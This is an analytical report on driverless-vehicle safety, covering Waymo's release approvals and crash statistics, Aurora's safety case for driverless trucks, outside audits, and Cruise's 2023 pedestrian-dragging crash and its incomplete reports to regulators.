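### Who approves a release, and how Waymo limits the risk

Three levels of staff take part in the decision. Each evaluation method has an owner, who runs it and writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the decision and is accountable for it.

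The board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after seeing a bad result. But it has no formula for combining the twelve results, and no criterion takes priority over the others. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number. They also say that a single event can block a release, and that this has happened. This flexibility lets the board stop a version despite good results, but the board could also accept a weak result when the company is eager to expand, and everyone at the three levels works for Waymo.

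The board can approve a version with restrictions. It may exclude a condition such as dense fog from the operating domain, install the software on a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow more of that mileage in some cities than in others. The safety of a system approved for moderate rain is less uncertain in a city where heavier rain is unusual.

A mileage cap works because expected harm grows with distance. If a fault causes an average of λ injury crashes per mile, a fleet that drives *m* miles should expect

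λ*m*

of them. Suppose that a new version contains an undetected fault that injures someone once every 2 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have about two such crashes a week. If the board allowed only 100,000 miles at first, the expected number would be 0.05.

For the same reason, a small trial seldom reveals such a fault through crashes. The chance of at least one in the first 100,000 miles is

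1 − e⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 5%.

Waymo would therefore have to watch for signs less serious than a crash. If the fault produced 100 near misses for every crash, about five near misses would occur during the trial, and the chance of seeing at least one would be over 99%. A gradual release protects the public well against a fault that causes frequent near misses, but much less against one that appears only in rare conditions, such as a power cut, because the trial may end before those conditions occur.

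### Aurora's framework for driverless trucks

Aurora has published the claims that make up its safety case. The top claim, in *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021), is that the company's self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five principles support this claim: the vehicle must be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora divides each principle into smaller claims, down to details such as who may have access to the keys.

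Two kinds of evidence support the smallest claims. Product evidence includes specifications, test plans and test results. Process evidence, such as an internal audit, supports the claim that staff produced those results carefully and with enough independence.

A sub-claim about stopping distance shows how this could work. A truck on a highway has to detect an obstacle soon enough to stop. At 75 mph, or 33.5 m/s, a loaded truck that brakes at 3 m/s² needs

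33.5² / (2 × 3) ≈ 187 m.

According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company's long-range lidar can detect objects more than 450 m away. That leaves more than 260 m, or almost 8 seconds at that speed, for the software to recognise the obstacle and begin braking. One possible defeater is dirt on the sensor, so the argument also needs claims about how the truck responds to it. Aurora's trucks clean their sensors with compressed air and washer fluid, and are meant to slow down or pull over if cleaning does not restore the view. Another defeater is that the software might detect an object in time but mistake it for something harmless, which a long-range sensor does not prevent. Uber's system in Tempe, for example, repeatedly misclassified a pedestrian.

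The fifth principle, trustworthiness, is an awkward part of the argument. It covers safety culture and outside review, which can make a truck safer, but it also covers public relations, which cannot do so even if it leads people to trust the company that runs the truck.

Aurora uses the framework as a template and writes a separate safety case for each kind of vehicle and use. The case for a truck with a safety driver includes claims about hiring and training that driver. When the company removes the driver, other claims replace these, so it is fairly clear what Aurora must show before doing so. Waymo's criteria give more detail about how managers decide, including their power to restrict a release. Neither company has published its full evidence, and Waymo has published only examples of the detailed claims in its safety case.

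### The observer in Aurora's cab

Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston on 1 May 2025. On some trips, an observer rode in the back of the cab. Just over two weeks later, Aurora moved the observer into the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the trucks' manufacturer. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said PACCAR's reason was "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", according to Trucking Dive.

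Urmson wrote in Aurora's *Updating our driverless operations* that the truck did not need the observer to operate safely. He cited the safety case, which drew on nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. Those tests would not cover a requirement that nobody thought to write. They may also not address PACCAR's concern, which was about its own truck, because much of Aurora's testing presumably concerned the driving system.

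Aurora told the trade press that no safety or technical problem lay behind the request, as Lockridge (2026) recalls in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. That is hard to reconcile with the companies' reasons, because prototype parts sound like a technical matter, even if nothing had gone wrong with them. A person in the cab might notice a mechanical fault that no sensor monitors, like the broken suspension part in SAE International's example.

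Reports also differed on whether the observer could override the system. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) said that the person would be able to intervene if necessary. Urmson said that the observer would not operate the vehicle and that the automated system would remain responsible for all the driving, including pulling over. Both may be true, since a person sitting at the controls can press the brake even if driving is not their job. But if the safety case gives the observer no role, it contains no evidence that they would be alert or react in time, and Uber's crash in Tempe is a good reason not to assume that they would.

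In July 2026 Aurora introduced trucks from another manufacturer, International, which run with nobody in the driver's seat. The company closed a new safety case for them before the launch, meaning it judged the argument complete. A member of its roadside assistance team sometimes rides in the rear seat, but Aurora says this person neither drives nor supervises the driving.

FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* cited Morgan Stanley analysts who said PACCAR and Volvo had not yet fully approved operation without an observer. The analysts expected PACCAR to approve it eventually, and Volvo to do so when it began its own driverless service in early 2027.

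By the end of June, Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a driver, about as far as four long-haul truckers drive in a year. That is too few miles to establish how often the trucks would have a serious crash, so Aurora still has to rely heavily on the rest of its safety case. PACCAR's request also shows that a truck's manufacturer can withhold its consent even after the developer is satisfied. PACCAR could in practice restrict the trucks, which no member of the public could do.

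### What the outside auditors checked

Waymo (2025) announced in November 2025 that TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing its safety case programme and remote assistance. For the safety case, the auditors read Waymo's policies on making claims, finding evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. They compared the programme with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and with guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. For remote assistance, they reviewed training and working practices against other AVSC guidance and spent several days watching the operation.

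Waymo passed both audits. This is useful evidence that the company follows a recognised procedure, but the auditors did not set out to determine how safe the cars are. Waymo did not say who paid for the audits.

The power cut in San Francisco came the month after the announcement. An audit of training and procedures could easily miss the danger of hundreds of cars requesting help at once, because each worker might answer every request correctly while the queue kept growing. In January 2026, a trained worker also told a car that a vehicle was not a school bus with active signals when it was. One wrong answer does not discredit the audit, but it limits what anyone should infer from the audit.

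Edge Case, a safety engineering company in Pittsburgh, spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case in 2026. It examined the structure of the whole argument and a sample of claims that it chose itself. It used UL 4600, ISO 26262, AVSC guidance and safety topics set out by NHTSA. Edge Case concluded that the safety case was well structured, substantively in line with good practice and actively maintained.

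Aurora hired Edge Case for the review and presumably paid for it. Urmson also sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or in writing or influencing reports. An auditor with no such connection would have been more convincing, though the connection does not make the findings wrong. The industry is small, and Koopman himself co-founded Edge Case.

Sampling is good at exposing widespread carelessness. If 5% of the claims had poor evidence, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them with a probability of

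1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If only one claim in 1,000 were faulty, the same sample would include it 5% of the time. No sample of existing claims can include a missing one, such as the claim that a car remembers an officer's signal. To find a missing claim, an auditor has to ask what else could go wrong. This is one reason it helped that Edge Case reviewed the structure of the entire argument.

### Criticisms of safety cases

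The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards in its safety case open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

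Haddon-Cave blamed careless work more than the safety-case method. He thought a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He recommended that people who knew the aircraft write shorter documents, and that these be called "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Waymo's rule that staff must resolve serious open issues by set deadlines targets the same weakness. But a long record of safe driving can encourage the same assumption that misled the Nimrod's reviewers, especially about situations the record hardly covers.

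Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has the more basic objection that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Taking more care may not remove this confirmation bias, because their task is still to argue for safety. She prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers assume that the system can cause harm and look for ways it could.

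Waymo has responded to this criticism. In the 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues cite Leveson and say that publishing the company's methods should help counter the belief that safety cases include only favourable information. The 2025 paper adds that certified safety experts write Waymo's safety case, independently of the staff who develop and run the evaluation methods. Those staff then check the descriptions for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

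Separating the authors from the people whose work they assess is a real safeguard and should help them find defeaters. Publishing the method helps less, because a company can describe an impartial procedure and still apply it with a favourable result in mind. The reviewers also all work for the same company, which benefits when a release goes ahead. Rewarding some of them for finding reasons to stop a release would be a stronger safeguard. Leveson's hazard analysis is compatible with a safety case, since it is a good way to find the defeaters that the case must address.

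Koopman objects that companies ask the public to trust safety arguments that outsiders cannot inspect. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of the evidence from a published outline, and a company's announcement of an audit usually includes only the conclusion. The companies can reply that they have disclosed far more than they had to, and that publishing a full safety case would help competitors and attackers. Both points are reasonable, but a company could still show the full case to a regulator in confidence.

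California now requires a safety case before commercial deployment. In 2021, Waymo proposed a weaker form of oversight to the US Department of Transportation, in which manufacturers would begin by certifying their own safety cases. Self-certification would require a company to write down its argument, which has some value, but it would not answer Koopman's objection.

### What the 2026 recalls show about Waymo's criteria

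In several of Waymo's recent recalls, the cars detected the hazard but responded wrongly. The car in Austin stopped for the officer before it moved off. The cars in the school bus recall had also stopped or begun to stop, then drove on because of a feature meant to keep them from blocking other vehicles. In a May 2026 recall over flooded roads, a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it could not safely cross and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Only the freeway recall in June clearly included failures to recognise the hazard, which were one of its two causes.

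The harder part of most of these problems was deciding which aim should come first and how long an instruction should last, so better sensors would not have solved them. Waymo's criteria cover the separate aims well. A car does better on impeded progress by keeping out of other vehicles' way, and on rules of the road by waiting for the school bus. A version could score well on both in ordinary traffic and still choose wrongly when they conflict. There is no evidence that the impeded-progress criterion led Waymo to add the faulty feature, but reviewers would be more likely to catch such faults if they tested pairs of aims against each other.

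The recalls do not prove that the cars posed an unreasonable risk. Absence of unreasonable risk allows for some defects, and Waymo reported no injuries in the autumn freeway incidents. At the end of November it still had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem, but keeping the cars off freeways limited the risk in the meantime. Waymo did change the software for officers' signals, but it began installing the update only in mid-September, more than four months after the collision. It could not easily have kept the cars away from such signals before then, because police may start directing traffic at any junction at short notice. Restricting the operating domain is therefore a good way to limit risk on freeways, which a company can exclude from every route, but works poorly for junctions where police direct traffic.

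The return to freeways is more troubling for Waymo. After the June recall, the company knew the hazard, had a specific remedy and had to decide whether that remedy was good enough. It resumed freeway service, and its cars entered closed lanes 11 more times in the autumn. If Waymo had published a limit before the cars returned, such as a maximum number of entries per million freeway miles, outsiders could tell whether the 11 entries exceeded what the company had accepted in advance.

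## Cruise in San Francisco: a crash and what regulators were told

When a driverless car crashes, regulators depend on the company for most of the facts because it holds the video and software records. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Cruise briefed its regulators the next day. By then, more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging, but those who gave the briefings did not mention it.

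Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told officials. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Exponent relied on data from Cruise.

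### Twelve seconds on 5th Street

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman crossing 5th Street against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking first. It carried her on its bonnet and roof, then threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, when it was 6.6 m away and travelling at 18 mph. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had started braking at that moment. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. A human driver usually takes more than a second to react, so Exponent concluded that a person would probably have hit her too. Earlier braking might still have made the impact less severe. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with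 a collision, but it did not plan for one.

The car's left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it drove on with her underneath, reached 7.7 mph, and stopped again 8.8 seconds after the impact.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how badly the car might have hurt someone, based partly on what the car had hit and with which side, and used that estimate to choose how to stop. A severe collision called for an emergency stop, while a milder one let the car move to the outermost lane, away from traffic. Exponent traced the wrong choice to an error about the woman's position. As she lay on the road, the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.

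The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the milder response should have left it where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop.

The software had also had trouble classifying the woman after the Nissan hit her, but that did not cause the second movement, because its collision response treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person. The car drove on because the software had her position wrong.

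The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Without such a fault, Cruise's cars could continue for up to 100 feet, or a full block, to find a place to pull over. The software had not recognised her, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. It briefly detected them but did not track them.

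The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but the risk depends on what is under the car. Let *p* be the chance that someone is trapped there, *D* the harm from moving if so, and *B* the harm from blocking the lane. Moving is the better choice only if

*pD* < *B*.

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a while, the car should move only if *p* is below 0.1%. *p* is seldom that low just after a car has hit something the size of a person, so the car should stay where it is until somebody has looked. Exponent thought an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

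### What the remote staff could do

Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona were connected to the car as it pulled over. According to notes from an internal interview, one assistant described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them to confirm this.

Cruise told the California DMV that the car had moved on its own and that remote staff gave their first input after its final stop. A remote assistant who understood the danger at the moment of impact would have had 1.8 seconds to prevent the dragging and another 7 seconds to cut it short. According to notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, remote assistance had rated the crash a "minor collision", which led the car to pull over. This account is hard to reconcile with the time available and with Exponent's finding that the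 software made the choice.

About eight minutes after the crash, remote assistants began talking through the car to emergency crews, who told them not to move it. The assistants could have been valuable witnesses, but Cruise apparently did not interview them until 10 October.

### The briefings of 3 October

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, and its executives concentrated on correcting the story. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", not yet knowing that this was false.

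A 45-second video of the dragging, compiled from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28. A contractor's photographs of a trail of blood were in a company database by 2:23. At 3:45 an engineer worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in a channel with 77 colleagues. Staff discussed the dragging at a crisis meeting at 6 a.m., and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

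The leaders decided not to amend their public statement. Communications staff kept giving reporters the false account into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at about the moment of impact. When a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October about the dragging, Cruise chose not to answer. His article the next day appears to have been the first public report of it.

Officials received different accounts depending on when they spoke to Cruise and how well the video played.

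| Time on 3 October | Audience | What Cruise presented | Did it make the dragging clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (Quinn Emanuel gives both) | Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No; the mayor's adviser reportedly noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Full video, which kept cutting out | No |
| 11:30 a.m. | California DMV and Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
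| 12:30 p.m. | CPUC | Summary by telephone | No |
| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | Full video file | Yes, for anyone who watched to the end |
| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Written one-day report | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport agency, police and fire department | Full video, played several times | Yes; officials asked, and Cruise confirmed it |

Cruise's staff planned to play the video at the briefing without describing it, then answer questions. But NHTSA had already asked by email how the car moved after the impact, and whether the car or a remote assistant could tell that someone was trapped. In a meeting to prepare for the briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. When the video failed during the briefing, nobody mentioned that movement.

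During the briefing, someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had done this. Cruise's employees disagree about whether their own engineer or a NHTSA official made the remark first.

### Did the DMV see the full video?

The DMV says that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting recalled playing the full video, with glitches, but one agreed with the DMV. The meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip, and an examination of the presenter's computer did not establish whether the full video had played.

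The DMV's later requests give Cruise's account some support. On 10 October the department asked for video with the nine camera views. Three days later Cruise showed it a six-camera version, and an official reportedly said this was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera one. The officials had therefore probably seen at least part of the full video. If it froze or stopped before the end, both sides may be telling the truth.

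Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video or tried to, but thought the dispute was irrelevant because Cruise should have described the dragging aloud. In a similar dispute, a CPUC analyst swore that Cruise had not offered her the video. Cruise's employee remembered offering it, and internal messages from before the dispute support his account.

The law firm found no proof that anyone set out to deceive regulators. Cruise is unlikely to have hidden a video from the DMV that it sent to NHTSA the same day. However, one interviewee reported hearing that an employee left the DMV meeting saying they had "dodged a bullet".

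The written reports are harder to excuse, because NHTSA asked on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report, and his supervisors did not add that detail. Cruise repeated the account in its ten-day report and stated that there were no updates. It first described the dragging in such a report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

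A year later, Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024). The admission goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding, but it concerns the report to NHTSA, not the meeting with the DMV.

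### Suspension, penalties and closure

Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked on 3 October whether to stop operating until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". It was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. But the crash was rare because people seldom land in front of moving cars, not because the software handled such cases well, so the same thing might have happened to the next person lying in a Cruise car's path.

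The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Before considering reinstatement, the DMV wanted Cruise to explain why it had not shared complete, unedited data at first. Three days later Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless service in every city. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 driving systems, with a software update that it said would have kept the car still.

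Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff in December, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The CPUC opened its own case over what Cruise had told it. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the case, which carried a possible fine of $1.5 million.

Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on 26 September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. In November, it accepted a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in the federal criminal case. The agreement lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms.

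GM withdrew from the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise began shutting down its programme, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. The crash may not have been the only reason. Cruise had been restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas that autumn, as CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reported.

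### Which failure cost more trust?

Cruise's incomplete disclosure hid the car's failure, which makes the two failures hard to separate. If Cruise had told the DMV everything on 3 October, the department might still have suspended the permits, because it said the car's behaviour was sufficient reason on its own.

The disclosure failure, though, probably hurt Cruise's standing with regulators more than the crash did. Both federal penalties, which totaled $2 million, were for what Cruise reported, not for how its car drove. A Highway Patrol official told Cruise that he and his colleagues felt "punked". Officials who doubt a company's honesty also have reason to doubt its demonstration of a software fix on a test track. The effect on the public is less clear, because many people would have learned of the dragging and the alleged cover-up at about the same time.

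Luu, an engineer who summarised the law firm's report, argues that the conduct it condemned is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. That may explain why so many employees knew about the dragging without insisting that someone tell the regulators, but it is a poor defence for a company whose products can kill people.

### What companies must report now

The reports Cruise got wrong were required by NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has made companies report certain crashes involving automated driving. In 2023, a company had to report a crash like this one within a day and update the report on the tenth day.

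The consent order also required Cruise alone to report every 90 days for two years on mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements. Cruise had to include the thresholds it used to decide whether to expand or shrink its service.

Reporting duties became lighter for the industry as a whole. Donald Trump's transition team reportedly recommended repealing the order because it required too much data. NHTSA kept it but relaxed it in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, which by NHTSA's definition include any in which a vehicle strikes a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. They report less serious crashes monthly, and only if the expected damage exceeds $1,000 and other conditions apply, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote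 Autonomous Vehicles*.

Five days should be enough for an accurate first report, since Cruise's engineers had reconstructed the crash in detail by noon the next day. But NHTSA no longer requires updates at fixed intervals, so a company has to revise a report only when it receives materially new or different information. A company that knew all the facts and left some out no longer has a set date for reviewing its report. Cruise did not use its scheduled updates to correct its report in 2023, but a more careful lawyer might have.

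The order also covers only crashes, so it would not require a report when a driverless car enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything. NHTSA had proposed a voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, but withdrew it on 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

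## Waymo's crash record and public trust

The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA help show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Independent researchers have found a similar reduction. The record provides much less evidence about deaths, or about dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash.

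### Which crashes count

A raw count of crashes would make driverless cars look worse than they are, because companies have to report very minor contact that human drivers seldom report to the police. Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

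Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on more serious crashes, such as those that injured anyone, set off an airbag, or seriously injured or killed someone. It includes injuries to people outside its cars and counts crashes regardless of fault. A crash counts only if something touched the Waymo car and the car was not parked. If a stalled Waymo made two other cars swerve into each other, the crash would not count. Police data also leave out human-driven cars that nothing touched, so the comparison is consistent, but it omits harm that either kind of car causes without contact.

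The human figures come from police reports and estimates of distance driven, for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They exclude freeways. Waymo then adjusts them for place, because people crash more often in dense districts. If Waymo drives a share *w*ᵢ of its miles in area *i*, where people have *b*ᵢ crashes per million miles, the benchmark is

*B* = Σ *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ.

Suppose that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8 per million miles. If Waymo drives half its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 4, the average human drivers would have with the same mix of driving.

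Waymo also corrects the injury benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo in effect divides the police figure by 0.68. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. Waymo does not adjust for time of day because the available figures for human mileage are annual averages, although crash rates are higher late at night.

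### The results to June 2026

The counts below are approximate and based on rates and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates. They treat the human benchmark as exact, so they leave out any error in the adjustments.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
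|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |

The reduction varies a lot with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of the total, and a car has few ways to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

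The main independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. It used the narratives in federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to select crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. By the same Poisson method, the 68% reduction has an interval of about 60% to 76%.

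IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The results differ more in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes. These are different measures, and Waymo's adjustment for busy districts may explain part of the gap. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

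Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones. If driverless cars braked so abruptly that other drivers ran into them, as some people suspect, these crashes should have been more common. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

### Empty cars and new cars

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from every company that files them. About 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. In a sample of the more serious driverless crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes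 to empty cars.

By a rough estimate, that sample would have had about 1.56 times as many injury crashes if every crash had been as likely to injure someone as those with an occupied car. Applying the same factor to Waymo's 183 crashes gives 285, still 72% below the benchmark. Removing the correction for unreported human crashes as well narrows the gap to about 59%. Both changes are harsh on Waymo, and occupied cars may drive on different routes and at different times from empty ones. The airbag figures are also reassuring, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

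Critics quoted by Infobae object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But Waymo says this braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. On those figures, it would prevent only about one crash in eight.

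*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the whole driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

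### How many miles would prove fewer deaths?

Deaths are so rare that even a very safe fleet needs an enormous distance to prove itself. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far. If the true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e⁻λⁿ, where λ and *n* are multiplied in the exponent. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than λ, that chance has to be 5% or less, so

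*n* = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

Kalra and Paddock used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer is

3 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would have needed about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. Waymo has now driven almost that many miles, but mostly while already carrying the public.

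A death during the count increases the distance required. With *k* deaths, the fleet has to drive until a human-like rate would produce *k* or fewer only 5% of the time. The expected number of deaths μ at that point satisfies

Σ e⁻μ μⁱ / *i*! = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*,

and the distance is μ / λ.

| Deaths during the count | μ | Miles needed to beat 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 250 million |
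| 1 | 4.74 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 646 million |

At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by June 2026. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, killing a 27-year-old man, according to Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died after he ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car, which drove off. *Data*, a newspaper report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes that crash from the federal filing.

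By these accounts, Waymo's cars caused neither death, but a fair comparison has to count both because the human rate also includes people who died because of someone else's mistake. At the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce an average of 3.3 deaths, and a fleet with that rate would have two or fewer about 37% of the time. Waymo's record therefore does not show that its cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, nor does it suggest that they are involved in more.

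With two deaths, Waymo would need about 525 million miles. It drove roughly 50 million in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would reach that total in another 15 months, provided there were no further deaths. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is not among the five areas in Waymo's analysis, but a count of deaths across the whole fleet would have to include his.

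The national death rate is also a crude benchmark. It covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, whereas this calculation attributes to Waymo every death in a crash involving one of its cars. Waymo has published a more suitable benchmark for fatal crashes but says its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

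The figures for serious injuries are better evidence. Waymo's cars had 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so it would be surprising if they were worse than human drivers at avoiding deaths. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. But simulations of human drivers' crashes leave out any new kind of crash that software might cause.

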